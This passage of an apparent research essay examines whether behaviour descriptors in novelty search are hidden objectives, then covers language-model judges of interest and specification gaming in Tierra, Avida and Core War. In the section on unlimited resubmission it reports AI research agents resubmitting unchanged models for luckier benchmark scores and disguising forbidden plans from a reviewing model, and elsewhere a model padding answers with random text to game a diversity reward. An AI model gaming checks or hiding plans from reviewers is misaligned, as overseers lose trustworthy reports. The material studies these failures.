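The success with 400 numbers seems to conflict with the failures caused by irrelevant points. Lehman and Stanley explain the success by the order in which NEAT searches. It starts with small networks and moves to larger ones, and robots that wander chaotically tend to appear late because they usually need a large network. Kistemaker and Whiteson suggest that the extra numbers added little, because a robot's earlier positions in the hard maze strongly predict where it will finish. Robots with different routes therefore mostly had different end positions too.

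To test this, they compared a descriptor made of eight positions with one made of only the final position, in three mazes. In the hard maze, where the positions were highly correlated, the two performed about equally well. In the medium maze, where the correlation was lower, the final position alone did better. Both results fit their explanation. But in the star-shaped maze, where the correlation was only slightly higher than in the medium maze, the final position alone made the search substantially slower.

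In the star maze, the final position was not the ideal descriptor, even though fitness depended only on where the robot finished. This is hard to reconcile with the sceptic's view that novelty search pursues the goal in disguise. Kistemaker and Whiteson found that many robots got stuck in the maze's narrow corridors and finished in nearly the same places after quite different journeys. They suspect that the journey, as well as its end, affected what a robot's offspring could do. Even so, they conclude that novelty search depends on prior knowledge "inherently connected" to fitness, and that finding a good descriptor may be as hard as solving the original problem.

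A good reply is that the designer has to know which features matter, but not how they affect the score. Gomes, Urbano and Christensen (2013), in *Evolution of Swarm Robotics Systems with Novelty Search*, add that the designer also need not know the order in which those features must evolve. They evolved groups of simulated robots to gather together and to share a charging station. On the charging task, some descriptors made the search less effective by opening up too many possibilities, but simple summaries of a whole simulation were enough to find good solutions. For the Chinese finger trap, a designer would need to know only that the position of the fingers matters. A search for new positions would eventually try pushing the fingers inward, whereas a score based on how far apart they were would discourage that.

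### Descriptors aligned with the goal

Stanley and his colleagues later gave the sceptic's point a name in *Quality Diversity* (2016), where they call a descriptor "aligned" with quality to the extent that finding new behaviours also tends to lead to higher fitness. Two signs of alignment are that each behaviour goes with a narrow range of fitness values and that neighbouring behaviours have similar best fitness values. Final position in a maze is highly aligned, because a robot that keeps reaching new places will eventually reach the end.

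Suppose the descriptor recorded only which way a robot faced when it stopped. A robot facing north could be anywhere in the maze, and once the search had found robots facing in every direction, the descriptor would give little reward for exploring further. Pugh, Soros and Stanley (2016), in *Searching For Quality Diversity When Diversity Is Unaligned With Quality*, report that some unaligned descriptors leave quality-diversity algorithms unable to find the best solutions to difficult problems. *An Extended Study Of Quality Diversity Algorithms* supports this with experiments in a difficult maze. These algorithms also reward fitness, but that was not enough to make up for the descriptor.

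This is strong evidence against giving the absence of a goal all the credit, especially because it comes from one of novelty search's inventors. It also limits what quality-diversity search can offer. According to *Quality Diversity*, most published applications use unaligned descriptors because people want variety for its own sake. For example, a designer may want walking creatures with different numbers of legs, even though varying the number of legs does not by itself improve walking.

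Pugh and colleagues propose running the search with several descriptors at once. One descriptor can then record the variety the designer wants while another helps the search reach good solutions. No single descriptor has to do both jobs, but someone still has to supply one that is aligned with the goal.

### Uniform sampling of behaviour

Doncieux, Laflaquière and Coninx (2019), in *Novelty Search: a Theoretical Perspective*, argue that novelty search, if it runs for long enough, behaves like uniform random sampling of the behaviour space. A program cannot sample that space directly, because it can only change genomes and then measure the behaviour that results. On their account, novelty search samples it indirectly.

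If they are right, the descriptor determines how likely the search is to succeed. Let q be the share of the behaviour space that counts as a solution. Uniform sampling finds a solution after 1/q samples on average. In a square maze 100 units across, a goal region with a radius of 5 units covers about 0.8 per cent of the area, so the average is about 127 samples. If the robots could reach a hundred times as much ground, the average would be about 12,700.

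The same calculation gives the wrong prediction when the descriptor is distance from the goal. If the farthest point in the maze is 100 units from the goal, then distances of 5 or less make up 5 per cent of the range, and the average falls to 20 samples. Distance should therefore work better than position, but in the hard maze it worked far worse. The theory describes the long run, whereas a real search has to evolve robots that can get past the walls before it can sample what lies behind them. If the descriptor hides the stepping stones to those robots, the search may never get past the walls, however large a share of the descriptor space the goal occupies.

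Two further papers suggest that the descriptor alone does not explain everything novelty search does. Doncieux, Paolo and colleagues (2020) hypothesise that it keeps favouring evolvable candidates after reaching the boundaries of the behaviour space. *Geodesics, Non-linearities and the Archive of Novelty Search* (Salehi, Coninx and Doncieux, 2022) uses simple examples to show that the archive counteracts biases caused by a poorly chosen distance measure. An archive may therefore compensate for a mediocre descriptor. Wiegand's *Population-Based Novelty Searches Can Converge* finds that simplified versions of novelty search do have two clear objectives, which are to spread the archive over the whole space and to pack it efficiently. Neither objective involves the task, so the task can influence the search only through how the designer defines the space.

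Whether behaviours are spread uniformly also depends on the scale of the descriptor. In the walking experiment, Lehman and Stanley squared each of the robot's offsets from its starting point, to match the fitness score, which was the squared distance travelled. Along a single line, robots at 1 and 2 metres get descriptors of 1 and 4, and the squared difference is 9. Robots at 5 and 6 metres get 25 and 36, and the squared difference is 121, so the same one-metre gap counts for more than thirteen times as much. Sampling the squared values uniformly would put three-quarters of the robots beyond half the maximum distance, compared with half of them if the unsquared distances were sampled uniformly.

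The novelty measure in that experiment therefore favoured exploring far from the starting point, and the objective was to travel far. The program was not simply maximising distance, since it also rewarded new ways of falling over. But its descriptor was less neutral than it appears. Repeating the experiment with unsquared positions would show how much the squaring contributed.

### Descriptors learned from data

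A designer can let a program learn the descriptor's numbers instead of choosing them. In a typical method, the program records raw observations of each candidate, such as camera images, and trains a neural network to compress each image into a few numbers from which it can reconstruct the image. Those numbers are the descriptor, and the program can retrain the network as it finds new behaviours. On some simulated tasks where rewards are rare, this works about as well as methods that use much more information about the task.

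In a maze filmed from above, little changes between frames except the robot's position. A network trained to compress the frames would probably learn to encode that position without the designer specifying it. If novelty search then solved the maze using this encoding, the sceptic could no longer object that the designer had picked the right variable by hand.

But the designer would still have chosen the camera. Suppose each picture has 4,096 pixels, of which the robot covers 20 and a drifting shadow covers 1,000. If the network leaves out the robot when it redraws the picture, it gets at most a few dozen pixels wrong, but if it leaves out the shadow, it can get a thousand or more wrong. A network that can keep only two numbers will use them to encode the shadow, and the search will collect runs that differ in their shadows. To prevent this, the designer must crop the picture, light the maze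 evenly or change how the network counts errors, and each remedy requires knowing that the robot matters and the shadow does not.

Some methods make the designer's choice more visible. *Discount Model Search* (2026) lets the designer supply a set of images instead of writing a formula for how solutions should differ, and the images determine which differences the program looks for. One of its examples is a search for pictures of a hiker, which leaves most of the hiker's appearance open. A designer who supplied only images of young hikers would probably get less variety in age, and might not realise they had made that choice. Still, other people can inspect a set of images more easily than the inner workings of a compression network.

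Learning the descriptor therefore moves the choice to the data and the training rule. This helps when the designer can recognise relevant examples but cannot describe what they have in common. Treating the learned numbers as neutral is risky, though, because a search can fill its archive with variations in something nobody meant to record.

### Results that would settle it

An experiment to settle whether the behaviour descriptor is an objective in disguise would need to separate the information a search uses from how the search uses it. Boldi (2023), in *Can the Problem-Solving Benefits of Quality Diversity Be Obtained Without Explicit Diversity Maintenance?*, argues that researchers who use quality-diversity search to solve hard problems should compare it with multi-objective search, which keeps several scores separate, rather than with search on a single score. Adding several scores into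 one can lose information that the search needs.

In the maze, one such comparison would use a search that rewards robots separately for their horizontal and vertical closeness to the goal. If this search solved the hard maze nearly every time, novelty search's advantage would come from keeping both coordinates. If it got stuck, the sceptic would have to admit that pursuing the goal was a handicap. It might well get stuck, since a robot in a dead end beside the goal would score well on both measures.

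Woolley and Stanley's maze experiments show that a goal-directed search can succeed with enough information. A search that scored robots for following the correct route solved the hard maze in somewhat fewer evaluations than novelty search did. But that score had the maze's solution built into it, and novelty search did almost as well with a descriptor that contained only the robot's position.

A more general test would fix the descriptor before anyone chose the goal. Researchers could run novelty search on end positions and then set tasks at random. Some tasks would depend only on what the descriptor records, such as stopping in a certain corner, while others would depend on things it does not record, such as arriving at a given speed or visiting two rooms in a set order. Random selection with the same number of evaluations would provide the baseline. If novelty search still beat the baseline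 on the unrecorded tasks, its advantage would come mostly from the absence of a goal. If the advantage disappeared as the tasks moved away from what the descriptor recorded, it would come from the descriptor. The work on alignment makes the second outcome more likely, but the star maze shows that even experts can misjudge which descriptor suits a task.

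## Whether a trained judge of interest can replace a formula

People can often tell at a glance that a variation is trivial, even when a novelty formula rewards it. They also often write about what they find interesting or boring, so the language model that Zhang and colleagues propose as a judge may have learned to make similar judgements from its training text. It could then select interesting variations as Picbreeder's users did, without the fatigue that limits people, but a search might exploit its judgements like any other score.

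### OMNI

OMNI, the system that Zhang and colleagues built in 2023, chooses which task a learning agent practises next:

1. The program tests the agent at intervals and keeps two running averages of its success rate on each task, one slower to change than the other. The gap between them measures learning progress. Tasks with a larger gap get more weight, whether the agent is improving or forgetting.
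2. A language model reads a description of the game and a list of the tasks that the agent already does well. It then labels other tasks as interesting or boring.
3. The program multiplies the weight of every boring task by 0.001 and draws the next task at random according to the weights.

Suppose an agent makes the same learning progress on 15 interesting tasks and 90 boring ones. It would spend about 14 per cent of its practice on the interesting tasks without the language model, and 99.4 per cent with it.

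Zhang and colleagues used those numbers of tasks in Crafter, a two-dimensional game similar to Minecraft. The interesting tasks included collecting wood and making a stone pickaxe. The boring ones were repetitions, such as collecting two pieces of wood, or three. They added 1,023 tasks that stood for things far beyond the agent's ability, and counted every attempt at these as a failure. Each method had ten runs of 100 million steps, and a task counted as learned if the agent succeeded at least 20 per cent of the time. These are the median results:

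| How the program chose tasks | Interesting tasks learned (of 15) | Interesting and boring tasks learned (of 105) | Average success on interesting tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| At random | 3 | 4 | 10% |
| By learning progress | 9 | 55 | 52% |
| By learning progress and the language model | 14 | 82 | 78% |

The agent learned more tasks overall even though it hardly practised the boring ones, probably because an agent that can gather materials for a pickaxe can also gather a lot of wood. In BabyAI, a grid world with 1,364 tasks, the three methods learned 1, 4 and 8 tasks.

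Zhang and colleagues also replaced the language model with an ideal judge of their own design, and the results were almost the same. The model could therefore recognise the kinds of triviality they had planted, which included combined tasks and the same task under another name. But this did not test gaming, because the researchers had written the list of tasks and nothing in the system invented new ones that might get past the judge.

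### Tasks written as code

*OMNI-EPIC* (Faldor, Cully and colleagues, 2024) dropped the fixed list. A language model reads a few similar tasks from an archive, including some that earlier agents failed, and proposes a new one. A model then writes the code for the simulated world and the reward. Before any training, a judge compares the task with its nearest neighbours in the archive as a second check. If the judge finds the task uninteresting, the program discards it and generates another.

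Faldor and colleagues tested how varied the tasks would become by running the system for 200 rounds without training any agents, assuming that every task could be solved. The tasks ranged from kicking a ball at a moving target to delivering objects and crossing moving platforms. The researchers then divided a map of the tasks' text and code into cells and counted how many cells the tasks filled. Removing either the archive or the judgements of interest significantly reduced the number of filled cells.

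Another measure counted tasks that were neither too easy nor too hard, that agents eventually solved, and that a language model rated as interesting. The full system also scored highest on this measure, in five runs with training. That result is partly circular, because a system that selects tasks using a language model's ratings should produce more tasks that a language model rates highly. The map avoids this problem, but it measures variety, not whether the tasks were worth learning.

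In the run that Faldor and colleagues illustrate, the agents learned 16 tasks and failed 6, and the second check rejected only one proposal. The proposals may have been good, or the judge may have had the same blind spots as the proposer, which was also a language model and had been told to propose interesting tasks.

### Whether models share people's interests

OMNI assumes that language models have absorbed human ideas of what is interesting. According to *Language Model Goal Selection Differs from Humans' in a Self-Directed Learning Task* (2026), nobody had tested this assumption by comparing models with people directly. The paper found that people and models chose their own goals differently in a simple experiment.

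Mathematics offers another test, because mathematicians constantly decide which problems are worth their time. *A Matter of Interest* (2025) compared how people and models rate mathematical problems and the reasons they give. *What makes a theorem interesting?* (2026) compared a language-model judge and a set of computable features with mathematicians' own selections, and found that the judge and the features complement each other. If so, a formula can still add something the trained judge misses.

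Herrmann and Schmidhuber raise the deeper objection that it is unclear how well a language model could tell a promising direction from a dead end in areas where people do not yet have intuitions, which is where an open-ended search is most valuable. Faldor and colleagues hope that a growing archive of discoveries would help the judge generalise beyond human data, but they leave this to future research.

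### An observer that can be fooled

Hughes and colleagues define open-endedness as novelty and learnability for a particular observer, so whether a system is open-ended depends on who judges it. Their example is a system that designs aircraft. A student of aerospace engineering would find the designs both new and learnable, but a mouse could not learn from them, and an alien with vast knowledge of aerospace would find nothing new in them.

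The definition accounts for interest only through the observer's loss function, which determines which prediction errors count. Suppose a program writes research proposals that all restate old methods, in wording that moves steadily further from the original. For an observer who compares only the wording, later proposals are harder to predict, but reading earlier ones makes them easier to predict. The program is therefore open-ended for that observer, although a specialist who compares the methods would learn nothing.

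Hughes and colleagues require the loss function to be fixed without knowledge of the system. This stops an observer from ignoring the products and inventing more interesting ones, but it does not stop a search from adapting its products to the observer. They treat human observers as the most important, because the aim is to produce things of value to people. A system that a language model rates as interesting is therefore useful only to the extent that the model's ratings reflect what people would care about.

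What a judge finds interesting also depends on its memory. Hughes and colleagues describe a person who reads ever harder Wikipedia articles and can no longer learn from them after forgetting the earlier ones. A judge that has forgotten an old result, or never saw it, may also mistake a copy of it for a discovery. OMNI-EPIC's judge receives only a handful of archived tasks because the whole archive would not fit in its input, so its verdict depends on which tasks the program retrieves.

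### Language models as literary critics

*Quality-Diversity through AI Feedback* (Bradley, Dai and colleagues, 2023) used a language model to score short texts in a MAP-Elites search. The team again included Lehman, Stanley and Clune. One model wrote variations on stored texts, and another answered questions about them. For stories about a spy and a politician, the score depended on the probability the second model gave to "yes" when asked about quality or relevance. Its answers to other questions placed each story on a scale, such as from romance to horror.

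The search produced significantly better collections than four simpler methods, as measured by the model's scores. Six people then rated 140 texts without knowing which method had produced them, with two people rating each text. Their ratings generally rose with the model's score, but the two were uncorrelated for scores between 0.995 and 1. Bradley and colleagues suspect that some texts had evolved features that raised the model's score but not the readers' ratings.

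The methods were also closer together in the readers' ratings. On a five-point scale, MAP-Elites averaged 3.90, while texts sampled from one fixed prompt, without any search, averaged 4.13. A search that optimized only the model's quality score averaged 3.53. We would expect this if the search had exploited the score, but each average covers only 15 texts. Shuffling the examples in the fixed prompt lowered its average to 3.50, so the prompt may explain as much of the difference as the search does.

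Bradley and colleagues also tried a cruder judge, which converted each text and a description of the desired text into lists of numbers and scored how close the two lists were. The highest-scoring texts closely resembled the description itself, "An opinion piece about eating vegetables and plant-based foods". In four matched comparisons, readers gave these texts average ratings between 1.3 and 2.3, and those chosen by the language model between 1.7 and 4.3. The search could still exploit the language model's judgments, but less easily.

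*Post-training Large Language Models for Diverse High-Quality Responses* (2025) found a similar difference in experiments that trained a model on school mathematics problems. The reward combined a check of the final answer with a measure of diversity. The model learned to answer correctly and then add random text, which made its responses more diverse. When the researchers scaled the diversity reward by the response's similarity to the question, the model added text superficially related to the question. The problem disappeared when a trained reward model judged the whole response.

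### Research ideas that only looked new

Judging whether a research idea is new requires knowing what others have done. In a study by Si and colleagues, experts rated research proposals written by a language model as more novel than those written by people. Gupta and Pruthi (2025), in *All That Glitters is Not Novel*, asked 13 experts to assume that such proposals were plagiarised and to look for the sources.

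The experts examined 50 documents. Gupta and Pruthi had generated 36 of them with a slightly cheaper version of Si and colleagues' method, using Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a 2024 model. Earlier researchers had published the other 14 as examples of what their systems could do. The experts scored each document from 1 (completely original) to 5 (a method that matched existing work step by step). A 4 meant that a significant part came from two or three earlier papers without credit.

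Twelve documents, or 24 per cent, scored 4 or 5 and had that score confirmed by the earlier papers' authors. Including cases where those authors could not be reached, the figure was 36 per cent. Two of the four published examples from Si and colleagues were among the confirmed cases. One proposed a "resonance graph" that corresponded to the weighted adjacency matrix in an existing paper, and the rest of its method matched that paper too.

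The study shows that even experts can wrongly rate work as highly novel. But people told to look for copying may find too much of it, and in four cases the original authors lowered an expert's score by two points or more. The study also had no human-written proposals for comparison, so it doesn't show that language models copy more than people do.

The generating system had its own check for copying. It searched for similar papers and asked a language model to compare them with the proposal, but this removed only about 1 per cent of proposals. To find out why, Gupta and Pruthi had a language model deliberately disguise 480 existing papers as new proposals, and tested whether two models could detect the copying:

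| What the judge had | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|
| The proposal and its source | 88.8% | 89.0% |
| The proposal and a literature search | 51.3% | 68.5% |
| The proposal alone | 1.3% | 32.7% |

The judges were good at recognising a copy when shown the original, but much worse when they had to find the original themselves. Gupta and Pruthi tested a commercial plagiarism detector and a specialised academic search system on 36 copies, and neither caught any. A better model of human taste would not solve this problem, because a judge could predict exactly what people find interesting and still fail to detect that it has already been done.

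These failures arose in a short search. The system generated about 500 ideas per topic, removed near-duplicates and held a five-round tournament among the rest, without breeding proposals over many generations. A longer search that rewarded apparent novelty would have more chances to find old methods that the judge could not trace.

### A filter for surprise

A judge can also decide only which proposals go forward, while another measure determines the winner. Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) tried this in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, using AI research agents powered by Claude Opus 4.8. The agents invented training methods to correct faults in small language models, such as sycophancy (giving in to a user's mistaken belief). Each method had about 30 minutes of training on one processor, and a separate program scored the result on several benchmarks.

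On their own, the agents mostly tried variations of one familiar approach. For sycophancy, 98 per cent of their methods trained the model on its own non-sycophantic answers. Chen and colleagues therefore reran the search for sycophancy and power seeking with one added rule. An agent could test a proposal only if Claude Sonnet 5, with access to web search, rated its surprise above 60 out of 100. Scores of 41 to 60 cover most solid, incremental published research, and scores of 61 to 80 are for combinations or components that most researchers would not think to try.

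The winning method's novelty score rose from 39 to 64 for sycophancy and from 42 to 66 for power seeking. Ideas from experienced human researchers scored 36 and 41. Three language models gave these scores, including the one that had acted as the filter, so the increase partly measures how well the agents had satisfied that model.

The benchmarks and a separate behavioural audit give more independent evidence of how good the surprising methods were. On the benchmarks, the filtered search did better than the original for sycophancy and about as well for power seeking. In the audit, where another model invented new conversations to provoke each fault, the surprising method was much safer on power seeking but worse on sycophancy, barely improving on the untrained model. With only one filtered search per fault, these differences could be due to chance. Still, the sycophancy result illustrates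 that a filter for surprise does not correct the score used to pick the winner.

Like a minimal criterion, a filter should be harder to game than a target, because scores of 61 and 95 both pass and the higher one earns nothing extra. In the story experiment, the judge's score was least reliable at the very top, which is where a search for the highest score ends up. A false pass also does less damage when another test follows. In Chen and colleagues' experiment, a dull proposal that passed the filter would waste half an hour of training and then have to compete on the benchmarks.

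OMNI uses its language model in nearly the same way, because the factor of 0.001 almost removes boring tasks and learning progress then ranks the rest. *Forty Shades of Blue* (2026) filters for quality instead. When training a language model to produce varied answers, it gives the diversity reward only to responses above a quality threshold. It still penalizes excessive length, the wrong language and formatting errors, because a response that passes the threshold may still look different in these ways.

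### Unlimited resubmission

In Chen and colleagues' experiment, a rejected proposal used up one iteration, and the agent could resubmit as often as it liked, which weakens the filter. Suppose a proposal's correct surprise score is 50, the judge's scores vary around that with a standard deviation of 5, and a proposal passes if it scores above 60. One submission then has about a 2.3 per cent chance of passing. The chance that at least one of 30 submissions passes is about 50 per cent.

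An agent that rewrites the proposal after each rejection could do better than chance by searching for wording that the judge rates as surprising. The filter would then act as a target until the proposal passed. Unlike a true target, it would give the agent no reason to go above 60, but an unoriginal method described in new vocabulary might still reach that score.

The agents in Chen and colleagues' wider study sometimes used similar tactics against other checks. Monitors flagged 39 of 1,601 methods for cheating. In 26 cases, an agent resubmitted an unchanged model hoping for a luckier benchmark score, which one agent called "a lottery on a fixed-quality model". In eight, an agent tried to disguise a forbidden plan from the model that reviewed proposals. Resubmitting sometimes worked, but only one resubmitted model reached the top three on its leaderboard, and none of the methods with disguised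 plans did.

Averaging several scores would remove most of the luck, as it does for noisy robot scores. With four independent scores per submission, the standard deviation in the example falls from 5 to 2.5, and the chance of a pass within 30 attempts falls from about 50 per cent to 0.1 per cent. Averaging would not help if the judge's literature search never found the original paper. Bradley and colleagues suggest using several different models, in the hope that they miss different things. Limiting resubmissions would also help, but would sometimes mean rejecting a good idea that the agent had explained badly.

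## Whether exploitation arises where no objective was written

Novelty search, quality-diversity search and interactive evolution all have a selector, which may be a formula, a grid, a person or a trained model. Artificial life worlds are built without one. The builder writes the rules of a small simulated computer, adds programs that can copy themselves, and lets them compete for memory and processor time. If programs exploit loopholes even there, dropping the objective does not prevent exploitation. Whether this counts as specification gaming is a separate question, because the term implies that somebody intended a different result.

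### Tierra

In *An Approach to the Synthesis of Life*, Ray (1991) objected that in most evolutionary programs the programmer decides in advance what counts as fit. In Tierra, he made the programs copy themselves, so anything that helped a program do this would count as fitness.

Tierra's memory holds 60,000 instructions. Each program occupies a block of it and has its own simulated processor, and the processors take short turns in rotation. A program can write only in its own block and in a second block that it claims for its offspring, but it can read and run its neighbours' instructions.

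Programs in Tierra mutate through random changes to the memory and mistakes in copying. When programs fill about 80 per cent of the memory, a routine that Ray calls the reaper starts removing them from the top of a queue. New programs join at the bottom. Errors move a program up the queue, so faulty programs tend to be removed early, and the risk of removal also rises with age. The reaper is the closest thing Tierra has to a written selection rule, and its rules do not depend on any task.

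Each run begins with a single hand-written program, the ancestor, which is 80 instructions long. It finds its beginning and end, subtracts one address from the other to get its length, and claims a block of memory of that size. It then calls a copying routine, which fills the block one instruction at a time. The program finds its beginning, end and copying routine by searching the memory for short marker patterns. The first copy takes 839 steps. After about 400,000 steps, roughly 375 programs have filled the memory to the limit and the removals begin.

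### Parasites and hyperparasites

A single mutation can turn the ancestor's offspring into parasites. The marker at the start of the copying routine is 1100, and the marker at the end of the program is 1110. If an error changes the first marker to 1110, the program's search for its own end stops there. It calculates its length as 45 instructions and copies only those, which leaves out the copying routine.

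The resulting offspring cannot reproduce alone. But when it calls the missing routine, the system searches nearby memory for the right marker, usually up to 200 to 400 instructions away, and may find it in a neighbour. The neighbour's routine then copies the parasite.

Parasites typically appeared within the first few million steps. They did not damage their hosts directly, but they competed with them for memory and had less code to copy. When hosts became scarce, most parasites had no copying routine within reach. Their failed calls counted as errors, so the reaper removed them and the hosts recovered. The two populations rose and fell in cycles, as predator and prey populations can.

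Other kinds of program then evolved in response:

| Program | Instructions | How it reproduces |
|---|---|---|
| Ancestor | 80 | Runs its own copying routine |
| Parasite | 45 | Runs a neighbour's copying routine |
| Resistant host | 79 | Copies itself, and the 45-instruction parasite dies out around it |
| Later parasite | 51 | Persists alongside the resistant host |
| Hyperparasite | 80 | Copies itself, and also takes over the processors of parasites |
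| Social hyperparasite | 61 | Copies itself only when a similar program lies next to it |
| Cheater | 27 | Lies between two social programs and captures control as it passes between them |

The hyperparasite differs from the ancestor by 19 instructions. When a parasite runs the hyperparasite's copying routine, the routine keeps control and loads the hyperparasite's location and length into the parasite's processor, which copies the hyperparasite from then on. Hyperparasites drove the parasites to extinction and left a population of close relatives, in which the social programs evolved. Ray suggests that selection favoured social programs because relying on neighbours let them be shorter.

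Parasites are not peculiar to Tierra. Hickinbotham, Stepney and Hogeweg write that their emergence in evolving systems of replicators appears to be inevitable.

### Claiming empty memory

Ray's later paper on the same world, *Evolution, Ecology and Optimization of Digital Organisms*, describes a clearer loophole. If every program gets an equal turn on the processor, short programs have an advantage because they take fewer steps to copy. The operator can remove this advantage by making each turn proportional to the size of the program's block, which Ray calls a size-neutral setting.

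At the end of a run of 15 billion steps with turns set in this way, Ray found a program with 36 instructions that doubled its calculated length and so allocated 72 cells of memory for each offspring. The extra 36 cells held nothing it needed, but they doubled its share of processor time.

The trick added steps to the copying process. The program's copying loop counted down from the calculated length, so after the doubling it had to count down twice for every instruction it copied. The loop had also evolved to copy three instructions per pass instead of one, a technique programmers call unrolling. Each pass took 18 steps, or 6 per instruction, compared with 10 per instruction for the ancestor and 5 for the same loop without the doubling. But because the program received twice the processor time, 6 steps took no longer than 3 would have otherwise.

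Unrolling the loop made copying more efficient, but claiming empty memory only took processor time from other programs. If every program did it, none would get a larger share, and about half as many would fit in memory. The trick did not show up in any score. Ray had not followed the run in detail, and discovered the trick by examining the code of a program that was there at the end.

### A separate test in Avida

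Avida, a later world, also starts with a hand-written ancestor, but its programs earn extra processor time by performing certain computations, as Agüera y Arcas, Alakuijala and colleagues explain in *Computational Life* (2024). Lehman and colleagues' collection of anecdotes includes an experiment in Avida by Charles Ofria, who co-created it. He was studying how digital organisms cope with high mutation rates, and wanted to stop them from evolving to copy themselves faster. Whenever a mutation occurred, the system paused and measured the mutant's copying speed in a separate test environment. If the mutant was faster than its parent, the system deleted it.

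Copying speeds stayed level for a while and then began to rise. Ofria discovered that the test always supplied the same inputs. Some organisms had evolved to stop copying when they received those inputs, so they passed the test and then copied faster in the main population. Any mutation that happened to halt copying on those inputs would protect a fast copier from deletion, so the organisms didn't need to understand the test.

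Ofria changed the test inputs to match the random ones in the main population, but copying speeds kept rising. Some organisms now performed the rewarded computations only part of the time, at random. An organism that did so half the time had about an even chance of passing the test and could then earn extra processor time in the main population. Ofria stopped the rise by tracking copying speed along each line of descent in the main population and removing any organism that copied faster than its ancestors.

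Unlike Tierra, this experiment had a written criterion with a known purpose. The organisms met the criterion but defeated its purpose, so the case is ordinary specification gaming. It also shows a weakness in pass-or-fail conditions. Competition to reproduce existed before Ofria added the test, and it favoured any fast copier the test missed.

### Copying programs from random code

Tierra's parasites came from small changes to a program that a person had written. Agüera y Arcas and colleagues instead filled a simulated "primordial soup" with 131,072 random strings of 64 bytes each. In each round, the system paired the strings at random, joined each pair end to end, ran the result as a program and separated the halves again. The language had only ten commands, two of which copied a byte from one position to another. The system never added or removed strings, so a string could multiply only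 by overwriting others.

To detect self-copying programs, the researchers compared the variety of bytes in the soup with how far a compression program could shrink it. Random bytes are varied but hardly compress, so the measure stays near zero. When copies of one varied string fill the soup, the copies compress well and the measure rises. In 40 per cent of 1,000 runs, the measure jumped within 16,000 rounds.

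Agüera y Arcas and colleagues conclude that self-copying programs arise mostly because programs modify themselves and each other. Chance assembly of the first strings does not explain the result. Only 3 of 1,000 runs showed the jump within 128 rounds, compared with 22 per cent when the researchers planted one hand-written copier at the start. Self-copying programs also took over about half the runs with no mutations and a fixed schedule of pairings.

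Whether self-copying programs arise depends on the language, though. In SUBLEQ, which has a single instruction, none arose even after billions of executions, although ones the researchers planted often took over. The shortest self-copying program they could write in SUBLEQ was 60 bytes long, or 25 in a modified version of the language. The first to arise in the other languages were much shorter.

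The things that copy themselves most easily are often not the kind the builder hoped to study. In Walter Fontana's earlier world, functions act on other functions to produce new ones. The identity function returns whatever it receives, so when it acts on itself it produces another identity function. It often took over the entire population, and some experiments excluded it.

Agüera y Arcas and colleagues had a similar problem when they put all their code on one long tape. If the reading and writing positions both started at the same point as the program, trivial copiers quickly took over. Moving one of the starting positions allowed more elaborate copiers to arise. These repairs resemble Sims's change to his speed score, although neither world had a score.

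Closing such loopholes can also remove stepping stones. In a version of the language Forth, a single byte can copy itself into the neighbouring string. Programs that copied whole strings evolved fairly quickly by building on this one-byte copier, and self-copying programs took over almost every run within 1,000 rounds. Banning the one-byte copier might have delayed the more elaborate ones.

### Programs evolved to fight

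In Core War, a game from 1984, programs called warriors share a circular memory, and each tries to crash the others. Any warrior can overwrite any instruction, including its opponents'. In *Digital Red Queen*, Kumar, Bahlous-Boldi and colleagues (2026) used a language model to write and alter warriors, and MAP-Elites to decide which to keep.

Unlike Tierra, this search has a written score. The warriors still running at each step split a fixed amount of credit. If one of two warriors crashes halfway through a battle, it scores 0.5 and the survivor scores 1.5. But a warrior's score depends on its opponents, so the same program can do well in one battle and badly in another.

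Kumar and colleagues first ran a separate search against each of 294 human-written warriors, rewarding success against that one opponent. Between them, the evolved warriors could defeat or tie with 96.3 per cent of the human-written ones, but the average evolved warrior could do so against only 27.9 per cent, so the searches had mostly produced specialists.

The researchers then ran the search in rounds, with each new warrior facing the winners of earlier rounds. Over 96 runs, the warriors became better against human-written opponents they had not met during evolution. Warriors from different runs also came to perform more alike against each opponent, though their code did not become more alike. This convergence was weak and appeared only in averages over many runs. When each warrior faced winners from ten earlier rounds instead of one, there were 77 per cent fewer rock-paper-scissors cycles,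 in which A beats B, B beats C and C beats A.

In a follow-up, *DEI* (Donaghy and Rastogi, 2026), four different language models evolved warriors in parallel and exchanged their winners. With about the same number of model calls, the four filled 80.6 per cent of the cells in a combined grid, compared with 63.0 per cent for one model working alone and 59.0 per cent for four copies of one model. The scores in the filled cells totalled 45.90, 20.46 and 29.85 respectively.

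The evidence on coverage is stronger than the evidence on scores. A caption in the paper gives the highest final total to the four copies of one model, which contradicts the paper's table. The mixed group's best warriors also beat or tied with more of the unseen human-written warriors than the four copies' best warriors did. But for three of the four models, the difference was smaller than the variation between runs.

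### Whether gaming needs an intention

One view is that Tierra's parasites cannot be gaming anything, because nobody wrote a goal or a test for them to satisfy. In the model of Goodhart's law, there would be no goal G for the measure to depart from. Ray argues that whatever does the copying determines the fitness function. The simulator does the copying in an ordinary evolutionary search, but in Tierra the programs do it. On this view, a parasite is an adaptation, like a tapeworm. Ray told the University of Delaware's Messenger that the programs kept finding ways to exploit each other, and that "this is just the way it works in the biological world".

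This view suits a builder who only wants to see what evolves, but most builders want more. Ray hoped for growing diversity and complexity, comparable to the Cambrian explosion, when many new kinds of animal appeared. On the opposing view, such hopes are the intention, and the rules for memory, processor time and removal are the specification. Ecoffet and colleagues take roughly this position when they judge an open-ended search by its experimenter's ideal objective.

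Even a soup of random code runs under rules that people set. *Evolving Symbiosis, from Barricelli's Legacy to Collective Intelligence* (2026) says that its self-copying programs arise from local interaction, not design, but adds that their interpreter is fixed. People wrote that interpreter and chose a language in which programs could copy themselves.

Even if the rules are treated as a specification, Tierra's parasites are not an exploit. Ray expected the operating system to determine whether relations such as parasite and host could arise, and he presents parasitism as one of the successes of his approach. The program that claimed 72 cells is different because it gained an advantage from space it did not use, even though the operator had made turns proportional to size so that no size would have an advantage.

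A serious objection to this broader view is that hopes are vague, so almost any disappointment could count as gaming. For example, two of Ray's communities died out, probably because their programs' genomes had grown too long to copy accurately at the mutation rate he had set. He had not hoped for this, but no program gained by it. "Gaming" remains a useful term if it covers only cases where a rule has an identifiable purpose and a program gains by following the rule without serving that purpose.

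The two views then classify the cases as follows:

| Case | Gaming, if it requires a written goal or test? | Gaming, if the world's rules are the specification? |
|---|---|---|
| Tierra's 45-instruction parasite | No | No, because Ray welcomed such relations |
| Tierra's program that claimed 72 cells | No | Yes |
| The identity function in Fontana's world | No | Yes, for experimenters who wanted other copiers |
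| Avida's organisms that stopped copying in the test | Yes | Yes |
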